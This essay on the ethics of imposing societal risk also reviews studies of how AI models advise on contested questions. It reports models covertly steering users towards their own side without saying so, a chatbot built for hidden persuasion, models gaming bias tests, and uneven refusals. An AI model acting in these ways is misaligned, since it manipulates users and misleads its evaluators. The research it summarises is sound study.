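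One principle is that nobody may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that this would produce "a society of stalemates". You could veto anyone who wanted to drive in your town, and they could veto your coal fire because its smoke reaches them. One objector among 50 million could block a nuclear plant, and another could block the coal station that would run in its place.

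It is hard to justify any particular cut-off below which imposing a risk on others is permissible, as the philosopher Robert Nozick noticed in 1974. If people have strict rights, stealing even a penny violates them, so a harm is not permissible just because it is tiny. It is then unclear why a tiny chance of a large harm should be permissible.

The other principle is to add up everyone's benefits and risks and allow whatever has the best total. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more than it loses, but the neighbours bear the entire health risk and get only a small share of the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a starker example, a choice between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1 per cent chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so anyone who minimises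 the total must expose the one person. Many people who understand the arithmetic would still refuse, though they might feel differently if the larger group were 10,000 people instead of 100.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, then asks what can override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough, as the example of the factory's neighbours shows. Requiring a direct benefit to the person exposed is too strict, because it would rule out a stranger's drive across Stockholm, which does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. But those pedestrians may drive too, and most people gain from an arrangement that lets everyone drive. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose product you never buy, while someone across the country lives near a factory that makes something you do buy.

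An arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair to some of them. For example, the lower class could do all the dangerous work in a society and end up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person at risk. Under this test, the operator of the nuclear plant has to justify exposing the particular people who live beside it, even if the plant does more good than harm.

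Those people already get some benefit from the plant because they use its electricity. They might also demand cheaper power or insist that another region store the waste. Hansson's condition is harder to meet for the flu research. People in a country that never received the resulting vaccine would bear part of the pandemic risk and get nothing for it, so the committee could probably meet the condition only if somebody committed to sharing the vaccine.

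Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting the people concerned by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. The next step is to look for troubling combinations of these roles, such as a director who approves a plant and profits from it but lives 300 kilometres away. An AI model could do this sorting for any user without recommending a risk level.

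Hansson called the 2004 proposal preliminary, and it has gaps. It sets no numerical limit on risk, so two people who both want an equitable system can disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk to the neighbours is equitable. Nobody can tally all the risks and benefits that 50 million people exchange, so an operator can easily claim that other exchanges compensate the neighbours for the risk. A hermit who gains nothing from cars, power stations or vaccines also seems to keep a veto over all of them.

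*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) handles the hermit's case better. In Steigleder's view, people have a right that others not expose them to relevant harm without sufficient reason, but everyone also has a limited right to do things that endanger others, because a general ban would take away too much freedom. So the hermit has no right to stop the traffic. People would still have to argue about which reasons are sufficient to justify a reactor.

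Compensation could make some risks fairer. Endörfer expects it to play a large part in any compromise, since banning highly beneficial activities outright is implausible. It would help a family that had to abandon its house after a small reactor leak, but not the people killed in an accident that caused 100,000 deaths. An operator that had just lost a reactor might also be unable to pay the survivors.

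### Why informed people differ

People who agree on every fact, and on how bad each outcome is, can still disagree about whether to take a risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by 2 years and one with a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The expected loss from the second treatment is 1.8 years, so someone who cares only about the average will choose it. Someone else may value every year equally and still give up the extra 0.2 years to rule out losing 18, and neither choice seems irrational.

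Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, represents this difference mathematically. Suppose a gamble has a bad outcome worth $b$ and a good one worth $g$, and the good one has probability $p$. Its value to a given person is

$$b + r(p)\,(g-b)$$

where $r$ measures how much weight that person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives the ordinary average, a loss of 1.8 years. One of Buchak's examples of a cautious person has $r(p) = p^2$. For that person the gamble is worth $-18 + 0.81 \times 18$, or a loss of 3.42 years, and the certain loss of 2 years is better.

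The same person would treat the plant's 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths as about as bad as 20 certain deaths a year, rather than the expected 10. They would prefer a coal station that killed exactly 15 people every year to the plant, even though they count every death equally. So a model should not assume that everyone who counts deaths equally will accept the plant as designed. It also needs information about how they feel about gambles.

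Buchak thinks some attitudes to risk are unreasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but gives the worst case too much weight.

### Buchak's argument for caution

Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should follow their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would ease a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You could reasonably choose either for yourself, but if you don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice.

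This holds even when a majority would accept the risk. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for a stranger. But if most people would risk using heat and a sizeable minority would not, Buchak still recommends ice, the safer option. If Buchak is right, a model's finding that six in ten people, real or simulated, would accept the risk from the plant could not settle the question.

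Buchak's reason is that you owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off. If you apply heat to someone's pain and they end up in agony, "it might have been a spasm" is a poor answer. "Heat might have made it much worse" is a decent answer if you withheld heat and the pain continued.

Buchak extends the rule to whole societies with a thought experiment made famous by John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which people choose social arrangements without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise average wellbeing, and Rawls that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Buchak assumes that they would take the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and reaches a conclusion between the two. If living beside the plant leaves the neighbours worse off than its distant customers, the neighbours' interests count for more, without taking absolute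 priority.

The argument depends on the claim that people can complain when someone takes too much risk on their behalf, but not when someone is too careful. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* finds too little support for this claim, and the acquaintance whose spasm went untreated might have a complaint about too much caution. The paper also describes Hecht's argument that a gamble for others can be permissible when it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. People in a town without reliable electricity could lack such a life, and an adviser who insisted on a very strict risk limit might prevent them from gaining it.

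Other critics attack the step from one person to a society. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that Buchak's method sometimes recommends choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people, which would be awkward for a theory meant to justify policies to each citizen. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) rejects the assumption that the choosers should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations.

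Even someone who accepts the rule may not know how to apply it. A flu pandemic can start in a laboratory or in nature, and the committee's research might help prevent the natural kind. Both votes therefore leave some chance of the worst outcome. The cautious vote is the one that makes a pandemic less likely, and the members disagree about which vote that is. The rule is easier to apply to the plant, because only one of the options there can kill 100,000 people in a day.

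### One user at a time, or all of them

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf a machine makes a risky choice. A self-driving car could act for its owner, or for the designers and regulators who determine how thousands of cars behave. Thoma calls this question the moral proxy problem and shows that the answer changes what the machine should do.

Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably take the certain rescue. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent choices of this kind can save 100 people for certain or 150 on average, and the riskier policy has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer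 than 100. The cautious policy would therefore almost certainly save fewer people.

If machines copy their users' caution, more people will probably die overall. If they follow the designer's view, they will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for sure, and companies or governments will control choices that individuals used to make. Thoma thinks designers have to choose one perspective because the two can require different programs.

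Thoma is writing about machines that act, whereas a chatbot only advises, so it can tell the user both that their caution is reasonable and that more people would probably die if everyone shared it. The designer's argument also requires many independent choices, and there may never be enough of them that involve disasters. Hansson makes this point about expected deaths in general, arguing that averages are a good guide to seat-belt laws, because there are many road accidents every year, but not to a nuclear war.

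The example plant shows why. If a country ran 100 such plants for 50 years, the average toll would be 50,000 deaths, but the actual toll could never be 50,000 because each accident kills 100,000. The chance of at least one accident would be about 39 per cent. A developer therefore has a fairly good case for building risk neutrality into advice about road junctions, but a much weaker one for reactors. Considering all users together is still useful, because someone asking about a single plant would not see the 39 per cent risk. A model can mention that risk and let the user decide how much it matters.

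### Reasons that everyone could accept

Thoma describes two ways for a state or company to stay neutral between reasonable views about risk. One is to let individuals decide for themselves, for example by giving each car owner a risk setting. But people who live near the same reactor can't each choose their own setting for it. The other way is to look for principles that people with different views can endorse.

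This second approach is close to public reason, the idea in political philosophy that rules binding everyone need justifications acceptable to people with differing values. Lawmakers could justify a nuclear law to citizens of any religion by arguing that "the survivors would lose their hospitals", because almost everybody wants hospitals, but "splitting the atom is a sin" would not justify it to citizens who don't share the religion behind that claim. Public reason does not determine a single acceptable level of risk, however, because citizens can defend both "every death is equally bad" and "nobody should face more than a 1 in 100,000 risk" in terms that their opponents understand and might accept.

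It is also doubtful that public reason applies to an adviser. Rawls meant it mainly for judges, officials, legislators and candidates for office, and excluded what he called the background culture, such as churches and universities. A chatbot cannot license a reactor, so it is more like a university than an official. But a popular model reaches more people than any single university, and an official can paste its reasoning into a regulation.

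It makes sense for the duty to give public reasons to fall on whoever makes the rule. A model helping a rule-maker should supply reasons that person could give in public, because other reasons would be of little use to them. A citizen who wants to work out what their faith implies about nuclear power is not making a rule, so a model can help them without translating everything into secular terms.

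### One plant, four users

The best reply therefore depends partly on what the user is going to do with it.

| User | What they decide | Whose risk tolerance matters most | What the reply should add to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Their own opinion and vote | Their own | Questions about their values, and what follows from the answers |
| Campaigner | How to persuade others | Their own, already settled | The best accurate case for their side, and the objection they will meet |
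| Legislator's aide | Which options to put in a bill | That of the people the law will bind | Several possible limits, with who gains and who bears the risk under each |
| Regulator | Whether a plant meets the law | The level in the law or official standard | How the legal test applies, and where it leaves room for judgement |

A recommendation is easiest to defend for the aide. A legislator has to argue for the bill in public, opponents will attack it, and voters can remove its supporters. A model might write:

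> I would start with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident of this size. The best objection is that a delay would keep the coal station running, so I would also find out how long the safety improvements would take and how many people the coal smoke would kill in the meantime. I'd hold a hearing near the site before the vote, because the residents bear most of the danger and nobody has asked them what they would want in return.

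The same recommendation would be inappropriate for a regulator who is deciding on a licence. The legislature gave that regulator a test to apply, and a model that offered a stricter one would be encouraging the regulator to exceed their mandate. If the regulator is revising the standard, their job is closer to the aide's, and the model can compare possible limits and the public reasons for each.

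*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues that deferring to someone's attitude to risk is more plausible when you are making a choice that would ordinarily be theirs than when you are setting policy. The citizen is asking for help with their own opinion, so the model has good reason to work from their attitude. It doesn't have the same reason to work from an official's personal attitude to risk, because the official's decision affects the people who live near the plant.

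The university committee member fits none of the four rows, because they have power over the experiment but no mandate from most of the people it could kill. Buchak's caution and Hansson's question about what the exposed people get in return seem to matter more for the committee member than for the citizen.

### When the model cannot check

A chatbot usually cannot verify a user's claim to work for a regulator. A false claim often gains the user little, because safety limits are public and the arithmetic is the same for everyone. It matters more if the chatbot changes the facts in its reply to suit the claimed role, and not only the emphasis. A campaigner who poses as an aide to get an impartial-looking briefing should get the same estimates as anyone else, along with the best objection to their own side.

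Many honest users won't mention their role, which causes a different problem. Mistaking an official for a citizen is worse than the reverse, because the model may help one person apply their own risk tolerance to 50 million others. A citizen mistaken for an official gets a rather dry answer and can ask for another. When the stakes are high and the role is unclear, the model should ask whether the user is forming an opinion or preparing a decision. If the user doesn't answer, it should at least point out who bears the risk and who has had no say.

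An AI system should not explain how to make a virus more contagious, whatever role the user claims. A committee member doesn't need that information to vote. An agency that wants answers to fit its legal mandate can set up its own version of the model, let only its staff use it, and write the mandate into the model's instructions.

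## What models do now when asked

On the same contested policy question, some AI models adopt the user's view, some give no verdict and at least one often argues for its own side. The most detailed evidence comes from *Advising or Convincing?*, in which Pradhan, Fore and colleagues at Amazon compared how six models argue a case on request with how they respond to someone who wants help deciding.

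### Arguing a side and helping someone decide

The study used 220 questions that have no correct answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI systems. They range from whether governments should cancel student debt to whether passengers may stand up as soon as a plane lands. Three of the six models are commercial: GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.6 from xAI. The other three, Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, have open weights, so anyone can download them and examine their internals.

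Each model answered every question in four forms, always in a new conversation. In the forced choice, it had to pick one of two opposing positions. The researchers call this pick the model's own position, a term that describes its behaviour and doesn't imply belief. In the advocacy form, the user asked for the strongest argument for one position. In the hypothetical form, the user said somebody had asked them the question, stated their own leaning and wanted help thinking it through. In the advice form, the user faced the decision personally and again stated a leaning.

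Two other AI models then scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which position it supported. Let $s_w$ be the score when the user leans the same way as the model's own side, and $s_a$ the score when the user leans against it, with positive numbers meaning support for the model's side. Then

$$\text{own influence} = \frac{s_w + s_a}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{user influence} = \frac{s_w - s_a}{2}$$

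Suppose a model picks "build the plant" in the forced choice. If its reply to a supporter scores +4 and its reply to an opponent scores −4, it has agreed fully with each user, so its user influence is 4 and its own influence is 0. If both replies score +4, it has argued for its own choice regardless of the user's view, so its user influence is 0 and its own influence is 4. A model that gives both users a balanced reply scores 0 on both measures.

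In the advocacy form, all six models argued whichever side the user requested. Their average user influence was 3.87, with almost no trace of their own side. They diverged when the user wanted help thinking. These are the results for the 50 policy questions in the hypothetical form:

| Model | User influence | Own influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 3.04 | 0.30 | 25% |
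| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.84 | 0.25 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.75 | 0.19 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.64 | 0.04 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly sided with the user. If they did the same with the nuclear plant, a frightened neighbour and an engineer who works there would both become more confident in what they already thought. This looks like deference, but the best version of deference also requires correcting factual mistakes, and a score for which side a reply supports doesn't measure that.

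Grok favored its own position more strongly than the other models did. On student debt, all of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Overall, it held to its position less consistently than it did on that question. When users disagreed with it, its own influence on the reply minus the user's averaged about 0.1, around the middle of the scale. Nearly all its replies reached a verdict, so it must have sided with some of those users and against others.

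Claude and Muse gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies, so they would look equally neutral to a user. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Claude on only 4 per cent. Muse's neutral replies therefore usually leave out a strong position that it would take if pressed, which is much less often true of Claude's.

All six models held back most on policy questions, and pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas. Questions about acceptable risk are both political and moral, so it is hard to predict which pattern they would follow. The models' answers may also depend on whether the user has to act. When the prompt asked for advice, user influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence hardly changed. A university committee member who has to vote might therefore meet more resistance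 than a student writing an essay about the same vote.

### Criticism without disclosure

Pradhan and colleagues also had two AI classifiers check whether each reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and whether it stated a view as the model's own. In the hypothetical form, 85 per cent of the critical replies did not state a view as the model's own. Claude did so in 42 per cent of its critical replies, GPT in 9 per cent, Grok in 1 per cent and Muse in none.

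Models criticised the user's position 46 per cent of the time when it conflicted with their own and 16 per cent of the time when it matched. In one example, a user thought it unacceptable to ask a friend about their rent, and Claude said it would stress-test this view "rather than just confirm it". It gave much the same introduction to a user with the opposite view. Claude then moved both users towards "acceptable", and neither could have detected this pattern from their own conversation.

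The 85 per cent figure overstates the problem somewhat. Equal numbers of users leaned each way, so the rates of 46 and 16 per cent imply that about a quarter of the critical replies went to users who already agreed with the model. The model was only playing devil's advocate with these users and had no opposing view to disclose. Grok's low figure is also partly due to the definition of disclosure, which excludes a flat "No" unless the model presents it as its own opinion, even though any user would notice the disagreement. Replies that reach no verdict but still give evidence mainly for one side are more worrying.

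The researchers could look for the source of this steering in the three open-weight models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect from a model's internal activity whether a user's position matched the model's own side. On policy questions, the probe was right 88 per cent of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53 per cent, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost perfectly. The researchers then altered the internal activity to push against the model's own side. In the hypothetical form, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's score also changed sign, but Muse's barely moved. A push of the same strength in a random direction didn't reverse the replies, and the original push made no real difference when a model was arguing a case on request.

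In every kind of conversation, the models seem to compute whether they agree with the user, but this affects only some kinds of reply. If that is right, developers could train a model to disclose its lean, since the information is already in the model. However, nobody outside the companies can repeat these experiments on the commercial models, where the differences in behaviour are largest. The full-strength push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, although a push half as strong shifted them in the same direction and left 96 per cent readable. The probe may also partly detect a general assistant-like manner instead of agreement.

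The behavioural results depend on AI judges and on one English prompt template for each form. Every user said which way they leaned, so the results don't show what happens when somebody asks about the plant without revealing an opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which could behave differently because of their training.

### What the developers' own tests can miss

Anthropic tests for political bias by sending a model two matching requests from opposite sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Its 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 Maverick in 66. The models didn't all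 run under the same conditions. Claude, for example, had its usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

When other AI models regraded a sample, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the original grader on 94 per cent of pairs and GPT-5 on 92 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. The AI grades are therefore consistent, but graders that agree can still make the same mistakes.

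Pradhan and colleagues compare this test to their advocacy form, which every model passed. The comparison is mostly fair because many of Anthropic's prompts request essays, arguments or stories, although others ask for analysis or the model's opinion. A more basic weakness is that the test rewards symmetry, so a model could score very well by telling supporters that the plant was safe and opponents that it was dangerous, with equal care. The test also covers only one reply at a time.

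OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal prompts led to more biased replies than emotionally charged conservative ones.

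OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses presumably had nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model treats a question about nuclear power.

OpenAI's test should catch a model that flatters both sides, which Anthropic's might miss. But OpenAI's test penalises a model for presenting an opinion as its own, so a reply that states a lean openly could score worse than one that conveys the same lean through its choice of facts. The grader is supposed to check for lopsided coverage too, but that is harder to spot than "I think". If a developer trained a model to improve its score, the model might disclose its opinions less while still steering users just as much.

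### Hedging in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models in use in early 2026, prompting them in 16 languages on 14 topics, including renewable energy and AI regulation. Overall, 85.5 per cent of pairs were graded even-handed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.6 per cent, Grok 4 Fast 89.9, GPT-5.4 mini 83.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 81.2. These scores are not evidence of a decline since 2025, because the prompts and the grader were different. On one subset of pairs, 85.9 per cent were graded even-handed when Gemini 3 Flash was the grader and 97.2 per cent when GPT-5.4 mini was.

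The graders did agree that models gave better help with the case for something than with the case against it. The case against had more counterarguments, caveats and expressions of doubt in all 16 languages, and scored an average of 0.43 points higher for such hedging on a five-point scale. Models rarely refused, but they refused to write the case against almost three times as often as the case for.

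"For" here means supporting whatever the prompt named, such as environmental policies, defence operations or medical services, so it is not a fixed political side. Models may hedge whenever they argue against something, or they may hedge because most people approve of the particular things on this list. If the first explanation is right, an anti-nuclear campaigner would get a firmer text by asking for the case for closing a nuclear plant than by asking for the case against the plant. The study did not reverse its topics in this way, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

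Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages, and measured where these fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Only 12 per cent of the variation was systematic, and the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of that 12 per cent as the choice of model did. The other 88 per cent was variation among the ten prompts used for each topic, and it remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output. A model's reply to one prompt about a reactor is therefore weak evidence of how it treats reactors in general.

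### Leaving the decision to the user

A model can be reticent about politics and still tell people what to do in their personal lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests. In each, a user wants the model to make an important personal decision, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason why the model should choose, such as stress. A high score means leaving the decision to the user. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

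A model can leave a decision to someone without accepting their values. Another part of the benchmark gave users an odd priority, such as caring about palindromes, that conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. Anthropic's models did worst on this part, at 25.1 per cent, because they tended to steer users back towards the ordinary benefit. A model with both habits might leave the neighbour to decide about the plant but nudge them away from an unusually strict or lax limit.

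These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Quitting a job also endangers far fewer people than approving a reactor. The benchmark treats deferring as the better behaviour, which people who want models to give substantive answers would dispute.

### Models' own attitudes to risk

Any recommendation about the plant also reflects an attitude to gambling. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The lower the sure amount a model treats as equal to the gamble, the more cautious it is. That amount was about 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. A model that goes purely by averages also scores 9.5 on this test.

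The newest OpenAI models seem to treat such choices as arithmetic, but Claude Opus 5 did not. It valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol valued it the same in both cases. Opus 5's choices also varied more when the researchers repeated or reworded the question, although the paper's text describes it as the more stable model. Its successor, Opus 5.5, very often refused to choose.

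Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. When the gamble was worth $10 million on average, GPT-5.6 Sol would have settled for a sure $9.2 million and Claude Sonnet 5 for $7.6 million. In more realistic scenarios, rewording was least likely to change a cautious choice when the bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing. Models might therefore give different advice about a reactor accident if the prompt adds "and the city's hospitals close" to "100,000 deaths", though nobody has tested that.

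Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that even odds reveal little about rare disasters. Buchak's formula, in which $r(p)$ is the weight a person gives to a probability $p$ of the good outcome, shows how little. A chooser who values the token gamble at 8 must have $r(0.5) = 0.4$. Both of these rules fit:

$$r(p) = p^{1.32} \qquad\qquad r(p) = 0.8p \ \text{ for } p < 1, \ \text{ with } r(1) = 1$$

The plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. That risk is as bad as about 13 certain deaths a year under the power rule, but about 20,000 under the rule that discounts every uncertain good outcome by a fifth. A chooser following the power rule might prefer the plant to a coal station that kills 15 people a year, while one following the other rule would reject the plant even if coal killed 10,000 a year. The two choosers would look identical in the token test.

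There is also reason to doubt that a model's choices between gambles predict its advice. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were coherent enough to interpret. A model's answers to a questionnaire about risks such as skydiving predicted how bold its advice was on people's real dilemmas, but its choices between gambles did not. The models were slightly more cautious than people on average and differed less from one another than people do, but the differences were still noticeable. When people gave their own dilemmas to two of the models, Grok 4.20's reply was about four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Terra's to be the riskier one.

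The user's own attitude to risk had no detectable effect on whether a model recommended the riskier option. This is only weak evidence that models don't defer to users. The estimated effect was 0.032 for the user's attitude and 0.051 for the model's, with margins of error so similar that the study can't show that one matters more than the other. The models also saw only the dilemma, not the user's questionnaire, so anyone who wants a chatbot to respect their risk tolerance probably needs to state it.

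*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated how dangerous a model judged a situation to be from how boldly it then acted. Six models and 100 people completed tasks in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The models covered a narrower range than the people did. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was averse to risk in investment choices, but how averse varied by developer. People may therefore get more or less cautious recommendations depending partly on which company's chatbot they use.

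### A test for societal risk

No published study seems to have measured how much societal risk AI models recommend accepting. The closest studies are *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which found that models' choices about nuclear weapons changed between runs and with the framing of the question, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which is about how likely a catastrophe is, not how much risk of one society should accept.

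Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly small test. They would describe four activities, such as running a reactor, studying a flu virus, building a dam and releasing an AI system, and state the benefit, the alternative and who bears the risk for each. The yearly chance of disaster would have eight levels, falling tenfold at each step from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. One user would state a strict limit, another a loose one and a third none. Ten wordings of each question would bring the total to 960 prompts. Five replies to each would make 4,800 per model, fewer than the 6,720 that Amayuelas and colleagues collected.

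The main result would be the highest yearly chance of disaster that a model accepts for each activity. Comparing its answers to different users would show how far it defers. If $U$ is the limit a user states and $R$ is the limit the model recommends to that user, then

$$\text{deference} = \frac{\log_{10} R_{\text{loose}} - \log_{10} R_{\text{strict}}}{\log_{10} U_{\text{loose}} - \log_{10} U_{\text{strict}}}$$

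A score of 1 means that the model's recommended limit changes as much as the user's does, and 0 means that it recommends the same limit to both users. Suppose one user's limit is 1 in 1,000 and another's is 1 in 10 million, and the model recommends 1 in 10,000 to the first and 1 in a million to the second. The users' limits differ by four factors of ten and the recommendations differ by two, so the score is 0.5.

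Researchers could also ask models about a 1 in 100 annual chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 100,000 deaths. Both average 10 deaths a year, so a model that treats them differently gives extra weight to the size of a disaster. Asking whether to ban the plant, as well as whether to approve it, would show whether models raise doubts about whichever option is proposed. Making the model choose in a separate conversation would reveal any leaning it had not disclosed. Researchers should also check that a frightened user and a confident one get the same facts, and have people from both sides of the dispute grade some of the replies alongside the AI graders.

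Researchers could put the same questions to the public, including people who live near such plants, to see whether models are stricter or laxer than the people who bear the risk, though this would not show which is right. They would need to count replies with no verdict separately. Conditional recommendations would also need a separate count, because a model that gives four limits for four sets of values has no single $R$. For these recommendations, researchers could record which values the model included and whether its selection changed with the user.

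## How far models change civic opinions

The most realistic test so far of whether a chatbot can change people's politics is a November 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly split 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used the unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

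Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions differ, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 21 percentage points in the overt group and 1 point in the covert group, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The researchers chose the subject for its links to jobs and money, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the covert group. They therefore added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen so that it would come up more often. By the end of the study, it had come up for only 60 per cent of the group.

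Rare openings explain only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only a fifth of the overt effect. A passing remark is a weak argument. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words of a conversation on basic income, and the overt one spent 212. Timing matters too, because the overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier.

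### When the user raises the subject

Someone who asks a model how much risk society should accept from a nuclear plant has already raised the subject, so they get little protection from models having few chances to bring it up. The overt chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but the same shift can't be assumed here because that chatbot was instructed to persuade and always argued against the user. A model asked for advice may agree with the user or say that it is unsure, so neither group in the main experiment shows how requested advice affects opinions.

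A smaller test in the same study comes closer to the choice between a neutral reply and one that leans. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a balanced account of the benefits and harms and others a more favourable one. People who got the favourable account ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media, and 0.101 more positive three weeks later. This supports the case for neutrality, since a slanted answer on a subject people had sat down to discuss moved them about five times as far as eight weeks of covert remarks. However, participants were not told about the slant, and an open recommendation that included the best opposing argument might have a different effect.

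An effect of this size can matter a good deal in a small group whose members all consult the same model. Suppose a university committee of nine is voting on the flu research, each member is equally likely to vote either way, and their opinions follow a bell curve. If a model moves every member $d$ standard deviations towards approval, each one's chance of voting yes becomes $p = \Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve to the left of $d$. The chance of a majority is then

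$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

This figure is 50 per cent with no influence, and rises to 53 per cent for the covert effect, 66 per cent for the slanted account of social media and 81 per cent for the overt conversation. Virologists are probably harder to sway than the average voter, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict a vote. If the members used several models that leaned in different directions, the effects would partly cancel out.

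### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In most experiments, researchers tell the chatbot which side to argue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The conversations averaged about nine minutes, and a typical one moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

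Models persuaded people mostly with facts. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Some of that link may have other causes, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims.

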